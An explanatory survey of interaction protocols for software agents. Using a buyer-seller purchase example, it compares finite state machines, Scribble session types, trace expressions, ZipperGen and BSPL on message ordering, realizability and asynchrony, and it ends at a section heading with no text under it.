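# Agent Communication Protocols: When Agents May or Must Send Messages, and What This Does to Their Interaction

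## What an interaction protocol is

An interaction protocol is a set of rules for a conversation between agents, which are computer programs that decide for themselves what to do and what to send, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. It specifies the agents' roles, the messages they can exchange, and the conditions under which they may or must send each message. These protocols matter wherever software acts for both sides of a transaction, as in auctions, banking, shipping or an ordinary purchase.

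A protocol specifies roles, such as Buyer and Seller, but not which agents will fill them. In an example from *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023), a paper on programming agents to follow protocols, an agent called Bob plays Buyer and an agent called Sally plays Seller. An enactment is one run of a protocol by particular agents. If Bob asks Sally for a ball and a bat in separate deals, two enactments are under way at once, and every message needs an identifier so that Sally's price for the bat isn't mistaken for her price for the ball.

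### Why the rules have to be public

If one team wrote both agents, the team could agree on the rules and build them straight into the code. That stops working when the agents belong to different owners. *Agent Communication*, a textbook chapter (Chopra and Singh, 2011), uses online auctions to explain why. Sellers, bidders and auctioneers each control only themselves. If an auctioneer could control a bidder's program, it could make the program bid any amount, which would defeat the purpose of the auction. Similarly, Bob cannot make Sally do anything and can only send messages and react to Sally's.

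Owners also build their agents separately, however they like. A web browser and a web server from different firms work together because both follow the published rules of HTTP, and either firm can release a new version without asking the other. A protocol lets separately built agents work together in the same way, however sophisticated they are. Chopra and Singh compare a simple bidding agent, which has a shopping list and a maximum price for each item, with one that reads its owner's correspondence to work out what the owner wants and would pay. The other parties to the auction need both agents to follow the same rules.

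A protocol has to make public what its messages mean as well as the order in which they can be sent. Suppose Sally sends Bob an offer, and Bob's programmer treats offers as binding while Sally's programmer treats them as advertising. Every message arrives in the right order, but the deal still fails. Chopra and Singh concede that many protocols leave meaning out and seem to work fairly well. In those cases the designers have agreed on the meanings privately, and an outsider who has only the written rules can't build an agent that works with theirs.

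A rule can also apply when the specification doesn't state it. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Strabo*, examined the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents. Its specification consists of data formats, explanatory prose and sample traffic. They found an unstated assumption that the shopper's agent has to wait for a reply before it sends anything else about the same checkout. An agent that doesn't wait could send a change to its order and then immediately send a request to complete the purchase. If the network delays the first message, the merchant processes the completion first, and the shopper may end up with an order nobody intended.

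### Speaking as acting

Messages between agents do more than carry data. The usual account of their other effects comes from the philosopher John Austin, who observed that to speak is often to act. When a judge declares a couple married, the declaration creates the marriage, because there is a convention about who may say the words and in what setting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives a soccer example. If the referee says "foul", it is a foul, and the state of the game changes. The same word from a player has no such effect, and a fan who posts it online can inform or misinform readers but can't make it a foul.

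Austin argued that one can rephrase any utterance to name the act it performs. "Send me the goods" becomes "I request that you send me the goods," "The shipment will arrive on Wednesday" becomes "I inform you that the shipment will arrive on Wednesday," and "I'll pay you $5" becomes "I promise that I'll pay you $5." Requesting, informing and promising are communicative acts, or speech acts, an older name that suits software less well. Chopra and Singh conclude from the rephrasing that the sender controls the act even when it doesn't control the outcome. Sally alone decides whether to inform Bob of a Wednesday delivery, even though the delivery itself may depend on a haulier.

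The rephrasing also suggests putting the verb in the message header as a type, such as "request" or "inform", and everything else in the body. Early designers of agent languages took this shortcut and defined a small set of general-purpose types. Chopra and Singh think this was a mistake, because each line of business has its own communicative acts. For example, a shop that quotes a price is offering to sell, while a broker who quotes a share price is only reporting the last trade. A short list of general types can't express that difference, so programmers add private meanings, and the agents again depend on agreements that outsiders can't see.

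### A purchase, message by message

The running example comes from *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2020). A buyer requests an item, the seller responds with an offer, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. If the buyer accepts, the seller delivers the item and the buyer then pays.

| Message | Sender | Main content | Earliest point at which the sender may send it |
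|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | the item | any time |
| Offer | Seller | the same item, and a price | after receiving Request |
| Accept | Buyer | agreement to that item and price | after receiving Offer |
| Reject | Buyer | refusal of the offer | after receiving Offer |
| Deliver | Seller | the item | after receiving Accept |
| Payment | Buyer | the price in the offer | after receiving Deliver |

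Two constraints concern the content of messages, not their order. The offer must be for the requested item, and the payment must match the offered price. A seller that answers a request for figs with an offer of jam breaks the first constraint, even though the protocol allows an offer at that point.

The table doesn't specify how Sally sets a price or why Bob accepts it. Sally may give repeat customers a discount, and Bob may accept any price within his budget. This reasoning is private, and the protocol governs only the decisions they express in messages.

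### May, must, and what changes

Three questions are useful for understanding any message in the table: may the sender send it now, must the sender send it, and what does sending it change? They are easy to confuse because, in a purchase that goes smoothly, every permitted step happens and has its usual effect.

Permission is the easiest to identify. Bob may send Accept once he has received an offer, but not after he has rejected that offer. Permission to send a message does not require Bob to send anything.

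The plain-English version is vague about what agents must do. "The buyer may accept or reject the offer" doesn't settle whether Bob may leave the offer unanswered, and a statement that the seller delivers the item could be a prediction or a duty. The Request protocol from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), a standards body for agent software, is more explicit. One agent, the Initiator, asks another, the Participant, to do something. The Participant refuses or agrees, and if it agrees, it later sends a message reporting failure, completion or a result. Chopra and Singh explain that the Participant may omit the agreement message unless the Initiator asked for a notification. So the same message can be optional in one enactment of the protocol and obligatory in another, depending on the Initiator's request.

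The effect of a message is a different matter again. On the account that Chopra and colleagues favour, an offer creates a commitment on Sally's side. When Bob accepts, Bob owes the price and Sally now has to supply the goods. Nothing about the order of messages reveals this. Chopra and Singh describe a purchase protocol in which the seller may send a new offer after the buyer has already accepted. A diagram of the message flow shows one more arrow. In terms of who owes what, the seller has cancelled one promise and put another in its place, which a buyer who had already accepted would probably want to know about. (FIPA defined the effect of its messages in another way, through the beliefs and intentions of the agents.)

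### Where the conversation stands

To answer any of the three questions, an agent needs to know how far the conversation has got. The protocol state is the record of an enactment that determines which messages may or must come next. In Purchase, the state might be "Seller has made an offer and Buyer hasn't answered." Who keeps this record affects almost everything else about a protocol.

Agents can track an interaction through a single record kept in one place. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, the merchant holds the checkout record and returns a fresh copy after each operation, so the shopper's agent knows only what the latest copy contained. Alternatively, each agent can rely on its local history, the messages it has itself sent and received. In the 2020 comparison, Chopra and colleagues require that an agent's own history be enough to determine whether a message it is about to send is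 correct. Bob can check whether an offer has arrived, but can't follow a rule like "pay only after Sally has received your acceptance" unless Sally sends a message confirming receipt, because the receipt itself isn't in Bob's history.

Agents' histories can differ because of how messages travel. In synchronous communication, a message is sent and received at the same moment, so when Bob sends Accept, he and Sally agree on where the deal stands. In asynchronous communication, the sender doesn't wait and messages may arrive late or out of order, so Bob may have accepted while Sally still thinks the offer is open. A FIFO (first in, first out) channel falls between the two, delivering messages from one sender to one receiver in the order sent. If Bob requests figs and then jam, Sally sees the request for figs first. FIFO doesn't guarantee the order of messages from different senders.

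Asynchrony also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose Sally has delivered and, after a considerable wait, has received no payment. She can't tell whether the payment is stuck in the network or Bob never sent it. A reliable network would help only if Bob had sent the payment.

Designers check protocols for safety and liveness in particular. A protocol is safe if it never lets the parties reach contradictory outcomes. Purchase would be unsafe if Bob could both accept and reject the same offer, because Sally might then ship goods for an offer that Bob considers rejected. A protocol is live if every enactment can continue to completion. Purchase would not be live if delivery had to wait for payment and payment had to wait for delivery.

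A small mistake can break both properties, as Chopra and colleagues show in a 2025 paper with a simplified purchase. After a request, Seller may ship and Buyer may pay, in either order. Seller's shipment message should fill in a field called "status" and Buyer's payment should fill in "paid", but in the faulty version both messages fill in "paid". Both agents can then write to "paid" at the same moment, possibly with different values, so the protocol is unsafe. No message fills in "status", which the protocol needs in order to finish, so no enactment completes. Both faults are hard to spot by reading. Even the correct version, with only three messages, allows twelve different orders of sending and receiving, and Chopra and colleagues use software to check them.

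### How much to constrain

A protocol restricts agents so that they can work together, but the agents belong to people who want to act as they see fit. Chopra and Singh illustrate this conflict with a customer who pays early. If the protocol requires delivery before payment, the customer has violated it, even though the merchant has lost nothing and the customer may have a good reason, such as getting the expense into this year's tax return.

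Adding more permitted sequences, such as payment straight after the offer or after acceptance but before delivery, makes a protocol more flexible, but each addition makes the agents harder to write, and the list of approved sequences remains arbitrary. Chopra and Singh would rather specify what the customer owes, such as payment before some crucial event, and leave the order of steps open. The customer may then pay early, but failing to pay is a violation.

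Strict ordering has advantages, which its critics acknowledge. Checking whether an agent complied is about as simple as checking whether a string of letters fits a pattern, and designers have mature tools for proving that a protocol of this kind will terminate. Looser rules also leave more work to the agents. If shipment and payment may cross in transit, each agent has to handle whichever arrives first, and agents that decide separately still have to end up in the same deal. Most of the case against strict ordering here comes from Singh, Chopra and Christie, who develop a rival style of protocol, so it deserves some caution, though the early payer is still a fair objection.

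### From Contract Net to language models

Protocols of this kind go back at least to Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), which let networked computers share out tasks by announcement, bid and award. Smith contrasted it with ordinary network protocols, which move bits reliably but don't cover "what the nodes should say to each other". In the early 1990s, a working group in a US defence research programme on knowledge sharing produced KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), a general language for agents to query and inform one another. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) set out a first draft. FIPA, which began work in 1996, produced its own message language and a set of standard protocols, but never won the commercial support its founders had hoped for. Interest returned with agents built on language models. Anthropic's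 *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced MCP, which connects AI applications to tools and data, in November 2024. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates the announcement of A2A (Agent2Agent), which passes tasks between agents, to April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an IBM protocol merged into A2A that August, and the first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026.

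The two newer protocols differ in where they keep state. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the July 2026 version of MCP as having a stateless core, while A2A tracks each task through a lifecycle and lets agents resume or cancel it.

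## Protocols that fix the order of messages

The simplest record of a conversation is a position in a script. A finite state machine is a script of this kind. It has a fixed set of states, and for each state it lists the messages that can come next and the state each one leads to. Written this way, Purchase has six states:

```
Start      -- Request (Buyer)  -->  Asked
Asked      -- Offer (Seller)   -->  Offered
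Offered    -- Accept (Buyer)   -->  Agreed
Offered    -- Reject (Buyer)   -->  Closed
Agreed     -- Deliver (Seller) -->  Delivered
Delivered  -- Payment (Buyer)  -->  Closed
```

Whether Bob may pay depends only on the current state. He may pay only in Delivered, because it is the only state with an arrow for Payment.

A state machine doesn't specify who tracks its state, and two agents that exchange messages over a network have no shared record of it. HAPN, a graphical notation for state machines that Michael Winikoff and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the problem by assuming synchronous messages, which keep both agents in the same state. Chopra and colleagues point out in their 2020 comparison that HAPN also has no method for working out each agent's part in the protocol.

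### One script for everyone, one for each role

With multiparty session types, the designer writes a global protocol, a single script covering all the roles, and software derives a separate script for each role. Scribble is a practical language of this kind, and it assumes asynchronous messages over FIFO channels. In Scribble, Purchase looks roughly like this:

```
global protocol Purchase(role Buyer, role Seller) {
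  Request(item: String) from Buyer to Seller;
  Offer(item: String, price: Int) from Seller to Buyer;
  choice at Buyer {
    Accept(price: Int) from Buyer to Seller;
    Deliver(item: String) from Seller to Buyer;
    Payment(price: Int) from Buyer to Seller;
  } or {
    Reject(reason: String) from Buyer to Seller;
  }
}
```

A semicolon means "then", and "choice at Buyer" gives Buyer the decision between the two branches.

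Projection is the step that turns the global protocol into one role's script. In the version used by Yoshida and van Glabbeek (2026), in *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq*, each message becomes a send in the sender's script and a receive in the receiver's. Any other role skips the message, but only if the rest of that role's script is the same whichever branch the conversation takes. For Purchase the results are:

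| Global protocol | Buyer's script | Seller's script |
|---|---|---|
| Request | send Request | receive Request |
| Offer | receive Offer | send Offer |
| Choice at Buyer | pick a branch | wait to see which message arrives |
| First branch | send Accept, receive Deliver, send Payment | receive Accept, send Deliver, receive Payment |
| Second branch | send Reject | receive Reject |

Both scripts include the choice between accepting and rejecting. In Buyer this is an internal choice, meaning that Bob decides for his own reasons. In Seller it is an external choice, meaning that Sally must be ready for either message and follows whichever one comes.

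Each agent now has its own position in the conversation. The two positions differ while Bob's Accept is in transit, but this does no harm because Sally can only receive at that point.

When a protocol has a third role, that role may have to be told about a choice it can't see. In *Concurrency and Asynchrony in Protocol Languages*, Chopra, Christie and Singh add a warehouse that delivers the goods on Seller's instructions. If Buyer rejects the offer, the rejection goes only to Seller. In that branch, their Scribble version has Seller send the warehouse a NoShip message, whose only purpose is to inform it of the outcome.

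Programmers can use session types in Rust, Java, Go, Python and several other languages. Instead of projecting the individual scripts from a global protocol, they can write the scripts directly and check them against one another. *Sound and Complete Characterisations of Liveness by Multiparty Global Protocols* (Pischke and Yoshida, 2026) compares the two approaches. Projecting the scripts and checking each program against its script takes time polynomial in the size of the scripts. Checking the scripts against one another is PSPACE-complete when messages are synchronous, so in practice large cases can become unmanageable. When messages are asynchronous, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can get every case right.

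Pischke and Yoshida proved that, with synchronous messages and the most permissive of the four known projection methods, the two routes accept exactly the same live sessions. Many researchers had believed that the route requiring less computation would reject some sound programs. Yoshida and van Glabbeek gave the first machine-checked proof that sessions typed from a global protocol are live, meaning that an agent waiting to send or receive eventually does so. Their proof also covers only synchronous messages, so neither result carries over directly to agents on an ordinary network.

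Trace expressions put the same kind of script in algebraic form. In *On Global Types and Multi-Party Sessions*, Castagna, Dezani-Ciancaglini and Padovani (2012) write ";" for "then", "∨" for "or", and "∧" for "both, in any order". In their example, a seller sends a price and a description in either order, and the buyer then accepts or quits, giving four possible runs. In *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols*, Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues (2019) use similar operators but also let the designer vary what "then" means and how the network delivers messages. Chopra and colleagues call the two languages Trace-C and Trace-F.

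An agent's position in a script doesn't record what the messages contained. Scribble's machine for Seller tracks only the names of messages and the types of their data. Figs and jam are both text, so an offer of jam in reply to a request for figs passes the check. A single script also doesn't work well for overlapping deals. If Bob and Sally repeat a request-and-offer exchange in Scribble or Trace-C, each round must finish before the next begins, so Bob can't ask about the bat while he waits for the price of the ball.

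Chopra and colleagues go further and argue that in Trace-C a seller who consults a supplier's catalogue during a sale violates both protocols, because Castagna and colleagues treat any message outside the protocol as a violation. This criticism seems a bit unfair. Castagna and colleagues say that they are studying single sessions, and that an agent can take part in several, which are managed at another level.

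### Scripts that don't add up

A global protocol is realizable (Ferrando and colleagues say "enactable") if agents that each follow only their own script produce exactly the runs that the protocol describes. Purchase is realizable, but many protocols that look just as sensible are not. Castagna and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds.

In the mildest case, the protocol puts two messages in order although nobody can enforce it. Suppose Bob must pay Sally, and then a warehouse must send a parcel to a customer elsewhere. The warehouse doesn't see Bob send the payment or Sally receive it, so it can't know when to send the parcel. The designer can repair the protocol by dropping the requirement that the payment come first.

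A more serious failure occurs when a role has to act on a choice it doesn't know about. Suppose Bob tells Sally either "standard" or "express", Sally sends the warehouse the same "ship" message in both cases, and the warehouse must then use the service Bob chose. The warehouse has to guess, so it will sometimes use the wrong service.

The worst case is a choice that no agent is assigned to make, such as "either Bob sends Sally a message or Sally sends Bob one". Each agent would have to know whether the other was about to send, and they can't agree on that without exchanging messages first. Castagna and colleagues see no obvious way to fix this without changing what the protocol means.

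All three diagnoses depend on the agents having no covert channels (ways of communicating outside the protocol). If Bob could phone the warehouse, the first two failures would disappear, but the written protocol would no longer cover all of the agents' communication.

### What "then" means

Messages can arrive in the wrong order even when one agent sends both. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a traveller, Alice, has booked an apartment and finds a better one. The booking platform requires her to cancel the old reservation before she makes a new one for the same dates. She sends the cancellation and then the booking, but the booking arrives first, and the platform charges her for a night in the old apartment. Alice understood "before" to mean the order of sending, but the platform applied the rule to the order in which messages arrived.

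Two messages involve four events, two sends and two receipts. Since nobody can receive a message before someone sends it, the events can happen in six orders. "Cancel, then book" has four readings, which allow different numbers of these orders:

| Reading | What has to happen | Orders allowed, out of six | Achievable without ordered delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send before send | Alice sends the cancellation before she sends the booking | 3 | Yes |
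| Send before receive | Alice sends the cancellation before the new host receives the booking | 5 | Yes |
| Receive before send | The old host receives the cancellation before Alice sends the booking | 1 | No |
| Receive before receive | The old host receives the cancellation before the new host receives the booking | 3 | No |

Alice can satisfy "send before send" alone, because she sends both messages. "Send before receive" then follows, since the new host can't receive the booking until she has sent it. The other two readings depend on when the old host receives her message, which she can't see.

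Stronger delivery guarantees make some of these cases achievable. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) describes delivery models ranging from an unordered "bag", in which any message can overtake any other, to mailboxes that put all messages for one receiver in a single queue. Alice can achieve "receive before receive" if all her outgoing messages pass through one queue. A separate FIFO channel to each host doesn't help, because the cancellation and the booking travel on different channels. "Receive before send" fails even with one outgoing queue.

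Adding a confirmation can ensure "receive before send", like the one Bob needs to learn that his acceptance has arrived. If Alice books only after the old host has confirmed the cancellation to her, each message comes from the agent that has just received the previous one. Ferrando and colleagues used software to check this back-and-forth pattern and found it enactable under "receive before send" with every delivery model they tested, including the unordered one. Every step in Purchase follows this pattern, so the protocol doesn't need the network to deliver messages in order.

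Ferrando and colleagues prefer "receive before send" for a related reason. Under the looser readings, many protocols are only weakly enactable, meaning that the agents' scripts never produce a forbidden order but can't produce all the permitted ones. "Send before receive" is so loose that nearly every protocol they tried passes, mostly in this weak sense. "Receive before send" is stricter and accepts fewer protocols, but the agents can carry out in full every protocol it accepts.

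FIFO channels are also less useful once a third party joins. Chopra and colleagues describe an indirect payment in which Bob accepts Sally's offer and then instructs his bank to pay her. The bank's transfer may reach Sally before Bob's acceptance because the two messages come from different senders. By their analysis, both trace languages reject this protocol. Scribble accepts it by having Sally's script read one channel at a time, so an early transfer stays unread until the acceptance arrives. Her position in the script then lags behind the messages that have reached her.

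Chopra and colleagues object that Sally might want to act on the money straight away. The only harm in this example is a delay, which seems tolerable. Their shorter paper describes a worse case, in which an agent waits forever for a message that can no longer come, while the message that ruled it out sits unread in another channel.

### Flexible Purchase

The hardest example for these languages is a simplified purchase that Chopra and colleagues call Flexible Purchase. After Request, Buyer may send Payment and Seller may send Shipment, and neither has to wait for the other. The goods may therefore arrive before Bob pays, the payment may arrive before Sally ships, or Bob and Sally may send at about the same time, so that their messages cross. This arrangement is natural when Bob has promised to pay if Sally ships and Sally has promised to ship if Bob pays.

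The main version of Scribble has no operator for "both, in any order", so the designer has to write a choice between two branches, one with payment first and the other with shipment first. Scribble requires a role to own the choice. If that role is Buyer, Scribble's tool rejects the protocol because the second branch opens with a message from Seller. If it is Seller, the first branch has the same fault. Some research versions of Scribble have a parallel operator, but Chopra and colleagues hypothesize that it would have the same problem.

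Trace-C has the missing operator, so Flexible Purchase is easy to write: Request, then Payment ∧ Shipment. The difficulty appears during projection. Chopra and colleagues replace "∧" with a choice between the two orders, as Trace-C's rules permit, and then follow what happens:

1. One agent must have the internal choice. Say that it is Bob, so that Sally has the external choice and follows him.
2. If Bob chooses to pay first, his payment reaches Sally and tells her which branch they are in. She ships, and the run completes.
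3. If Bob chooses shipment first, his script has him wait for the goods. Waiting sends no message, so Sally never learns what he chose.
4. Sally's script has her wait for Bob's choice. Both agents wait, and the protocol is deadlocked.

Giving Sally the internal choice produces the same deadlock with the roles swapped. This problem, in which agents have to make matching decisions without seeing each other's, is called nonlocal choice. In the seller's bargain from Castagna and colleagues, "∧" caused no such problem because the seller sent both the price and the description and could pick the order alone.

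The verdict on Trace-C needs a qualification, because Castagna and colleagues don't require an implementation to show every order that "∧" allows. Their rules let the designer choose one order, such as payment and then shipment, and still count the implementation as correct. Under those rules Flexible Purchase does have a projection, and Bob and Sally can complete the deal, but always in the same order.

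The rejection is more doubtful for Trace-F, because it seems to come from translating "∧" into a choice more than from Trace-F itself. Chopra and colleagues again write "∧" out as a choice and find that the choice is nonlocal under every reading of "then", on both FIFO and unordered networks. Ferrando and colleagues' results confirm that a choice between one agent's message and the other's fails under all four readings unless delivery is nearly synchronous. But their projection rule copies every operator, including "∧", into each role's script, as Chopra and colleagues note. If "∧" stays, Bob's script lets him pay and receive the goods in either order, Sally's lets her ship and receive the money in either order, and neither has to guess the other's choice. With "then" read as "send before send", these scripts allow all three kinds of run and never break the protocol.

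HAPN handles Flexible Purchase with variables. After Request, the machine stays in one state, where Buyer may send Payment if "paid" has no value yet and Seller may send Shipment if "shipped" has none. Each message sets its variable, and the machine moves to its final state once both have values. This covers payment first and shipment first without a choice between branches. It misses the run in which the messages cross. With synchronous messages, one is always complete before the other begins, so the machine has no way to represent two in transit. The variables also have to be visible to both agents at once, which amounts to a shared record. (BSPL, a language that specifies what an agent must know before it sends a message, allows all three runs.)

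### Giving every choice an owner

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) proposes a language that avoids nonlocal choice by construction. The language, implemented in Python as ZipperGen, is based on message sequence charts, which are diagrams with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. A designer can combine messages, local actions, branches and loops. A local action can be a call to a language model or a tool, or a decision by a person. Every branch and loop names one participant as its owner, and only the owner decides which way it goes.

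A protocol that names an owner for a choice must also let the other participants find out what the owner decided. Bollig and colleagues show this using a loop with two participants, A and B. On each round, A tosses a coin and B performs some step of its own. The loop continues as long as the coin comes up heads. A and B must therefore go through the same number of rounds, but only A sees the coin, and the loop contains no messages between them. B can't tell whether to take another step or stop, so any correct implementation has to send B a signal each round.

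ZipperGen adds these signals during projection. Whenever an owner decides a branch or a loop, its script sends a control message to every other participant that appears in either branch, or in the body or exit of the loop. The message carries "true" or "false" and a tag for that decision, and the recipients' scripts branch on the value. The NoShip message in the warehouse example did a similar job, but there the designer had to think of it. Bollig and colleagues point to an earlier system, HasChor, that also broadcasts the outcome of each condition. These signals add traffic, at most one message per decision for each participant other than the owner.

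Control messages also help agents receive messages in the right order. In one of their examples, a planner decides whether a person should review a plan, a second agent carries out the plan, and an orchestrator combines the results. Any review can run at the same time as the execution. If the orchestrator took messages as they arrived, it might take the execution result before the review, which its script doesn't allow, and get stuck. The planner sends it a control message to tell it that a review is coming, so it waits for the review first, much as Sally's Scribble script waits for Bob's acceptance.

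Each participant therefore keeps its own position, and the control messages realign the positions after every decision. The ZipperGen implementation also keeps a central database of messages, decisions and results, from which it can resume a run after a restart, although the theory doesn't depend on a central record.

Flexible Purchase can run in ZipperGen if one participant owns the decision about order. Bob could decide whether to pay first or wait for the goods, and Sally would then receive a control message with his decision. This removes the deadlock because Sally is now told when Bob is waiting. But the protocol loses flexibility, because Bob's and Sally's messages still can't cross. The language treats a message as one step, and each participant handles its part of one step before its part of the next. If payment comes first in the workflow, Sally's script has her receive it before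 she ships. The reviewer and the executor could overlap because they are different participants, but that doesn't help two agents that are writing to each other.

In exchange, the guarantee covers every workflow that passes the language's type checks. Bollig and colleagues proved, and checked with the proof assistant Lean, that the separate scripts match the global workflow. Every run of the workflow has a counterpart among the scripts, and every completed run of the scripts becomes a run of the workflow once the control messages are deleted. They also proved that the scripts cannot deadlock, meaning that any partial run can be extended to a complete one. The hard part of the proof is that participants finish a step at different times, so some start the next step while others are still on the previous one. They show that the slower participants can always catch up consistently.

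The deadlock result is about what remains possible, and a few assumptions stand between it and a run that actually finishes:

- Messages travel over FIFO channels.
- Every loop eventually ends, because its owner eventually decides to stop.
- Every model call, tool call and human decision eventually returns. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts for future work.
- Whatever schedules the participants gives each of them a turn. The theorem makes no claim about fairness.

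The theorem also does not cover what the models write. ZipperGen treats a model call as a black box with typed inputs and a typed output. In one example workflow, two models exchange verdicts on whether a patient has a given condition, such as sepsis, until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. The theorem rules out a deadlock in this exchange, but the models can still agree on the wrong diagnosis.

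A small experiment by Bollig and colleagues shows the same gap. They asked six models, all well behind today's best, to write ZipperGen workflows that would split an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts in each. Three of the models never produced a workflow that passed the checks. The other three produced 28 that did, and all 28 ran to completion, but six gave the wrong answer. The instructions said that if the problem involved a division by zero, the whole result should be 0. The faulty workflows set only the division to 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 passed the checks on its first attempt in all ten runs and got the right answer in six.

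## Protocols that say what an agent must know before it speaks

Messages can be put in order without a script. A bank can't transfer money until it knows the amount and the account, so a transfer has to follow some message that contains both, whether or not anyone writes that order down. Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, built the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) on this observation. For each message, the designer lists the information it carries and marks which parts the sender must already know. The order of the messages follows from these markings, and BSPL has no operators for sequence or choice. Researchers call protocols of this kind information protocols.

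### Parameters, keys and markings

In BSPL, one line describes one message. The seller's offer, for example, is `Offer[in ID, in item, out price]`. The names in square brackets are parameters, which are slots for pieces of information such as the item or the price. The table shows how Chopra and colleagues mark the parameters of Purchase in their 2020 comparison:

| Message | Sender | Marked "in" | Marked "out" |
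|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | none | ID, item |
| Offer | Seller | ID, item | price |
| Accept | Buyer | ID, item, price | decision, address |
| Reject | Buyer | ID, item, price | decision, OK |
| Deliver | Seller | ID, item, address | dropOff |
| Payment | Buyer | ID, price, dropOff | OK |

A separate line lists the parameters of the whole protocol, which are ID, item, price, decision and OK. ID is the key, which means that its value identifies the enactment. Within one enactment, every other parameter can have only one value, a condition called integrity. If Bob's request has ID 1 and item "fig", an offer with ID 1 and item "jam" breaks the protocol. An offer of jam with ID 2 belongs to a different enactment.

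Each parameter of a message has a marking that concerns the sender's knowledge at the moment of sending:

- **in**: the sender already knows the value, from a message it has sent or received.
- **out**: the sender has no value yet and supplies one in this message.
- **nil**: the sender has no value yet, and this message doesn't supply one.

An agent may send a message when its local history holds a value for every "in" parameter and no value for any "out" or "nil" parameter, counting only values from the same enactment. In symbols, let K be the set of parameters whose values the agent knows in that enactment. The agent may send message m if

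in(m) ⊆ K and (out(m) ∪ nil(m)) ∩ K = ∅

Sending m adds out(m) to the sender's K, and receiving m adds in(m) and out(m) to the receiver's K. Nothing is ever removed from K. Information causality is BSPL's term for the dependence of messages on earlier information.

Singh uses "nil", which Purchase doesn't need, in a variant where either party can set the price. Bob's request has two versions. One marks the price "out", so he names a price, and the other marks it "nil", so he leaves it open. If Bob named a price, Sally's offer marks it "in" and she can only repeat it. If he didn't, her offer marks it "out" and she has to supply one.

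### One purchase, value by value

Suppose Bob wants figs and Sally charges $10. The table lists every sending and receipt in enactment 1, in order. The last column lists the messages that Bob or Sally may send next.

| Event | Values in Bob's history | Values in Sally's history | Open now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sends Request | 1, fig | none | nothing |
| Sally receives Request | 1, fig | 1, fig | Offer |
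| Sally sends Offer | 1, fig | 1, fig, $10 | nothing |
| Bob receives Offer | 1, fig, $10 | 1, fig, $10 | Accept, Reject |
| Bob sends Accept | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane | 1, fig, $10 | nothing |
| Sally receives Accept | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane | Deliver |
| Sally sends Deliver | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane, porch | nothing |
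| Bob receives Deliver | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane, porch | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane, porch | Payment |
| Bob sends Payment | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane, porch, paid | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane, porch | nothing |
| Sally receives Payment | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane, porch, paid | 1, fig, $10, yes, 4 Mill Lane, porch, paid | nothing |

Offer comes after Request, although no line of the protocol states that order. Offer marks ID and item "in", and only Request creates them, so Sally does not know their values until a request reaches her. The designer could list the six messages in reverse order without changing the protocol.

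Accept and Reject exclude each other because both mark "decision" as "out". Once Bob sends Accept, his history contains a decision, and Reject no longer satisfies the rule. The markings also enforce the two constraints on content in Purchase. Offer marks the item "in", so Sally has to offer the figs that Bob asked for, and Payment marks the price "in", so Bob has to pay the $10 that Sally quoted.

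Meanwhile, Bob can request jam under ID 2. Chopra and colleagues describe four ways two exchanges of request and offer can proceed. Bob may wait for the first offer before he sends the second request, Sally may answer the two requests in reverse order, the second request may cross the first offer in transit, or the two requests may arrive out of order. A single BSPL protocol with two messages allows all four. Scribble, HAPN and the trace languages allow only the one in which Bob waits.

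Singh made it a principle of BSPL that no global record of the conversation should be necessary, so the only protocol state that matters to an agent is its own history. Bob and Sally each see only their own column of the table and learn about the other's only through messages.

### Late, early and duplicate messages

Chopra and colleagues set two conditions that let agents work over a network with no guarantees about order:

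- **Emission correctness**: a sender can judge whether a message is correct from its own history.
- **Reception correctness**: any message that was correct to send is correct to receive.

Emission correctness means that whether an agent may send a message can't depend on events it hasn't observed, on the future, or on private beliefs. The case for reception correctness is that a receiver can't undo a receipt. If receiving a message at some moment would be wrong, either the sender should never have been free to send it or the network has to hold it back. To hold it back, the network would have to apply business rules, such as those for purchases, which Chopra and colleagues want to keep out of the network. BSPL meets both conditions because its rule restricts only sending.

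Flexible Purchase, which several of the ordering languages could not handle, then needs no special treatment. Request marks the ID and the item "out". Shipment and Payment both mark these two "in", and each creates one new value, "shipped" for Shipment and "paid" for Payment.

Bob knows the ID and the item as soon as he has sent the request, so he may pay. Sally knows them as soon as she receives the request, so she may ship. Neither the payment message nor the shipping message uses information that the other creates, so either can be sent first, or both can be in transit at once. The protocol has no alternative branches, so neither agent has to guess which one the other chose.

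The network may also deliver messages out of order. Suppose Bob sends the request and then the payment, and the payment arrives first. It contains the ID and the item, which is all Sally needs to ship, and Chopra and colleagues point out that she may do so without having seen the request. She learns nothing new from the request when it arrives. A duplicate also adds nothing, so an agent that suspects a message was lost can send it again. Christie and colleagues run their agents over UDP, a basic internet service that guarantees neither delivery nor order.

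BSPL makes recovery from a lost message safe, but it doesn't perform the recovery. If Bob's request is lost and he neither resends it nor pays, Sally never learns that he wanted figs.

The indirect payment works too. If the bank's transfer arrives before Bob's acceptance, Sally can use it at once because it contains the ID and the price, and the acceptance supplies Bob's decision later. However, her program must be able to handle payment for an offer before it has received an acceptance.

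### Order by convention

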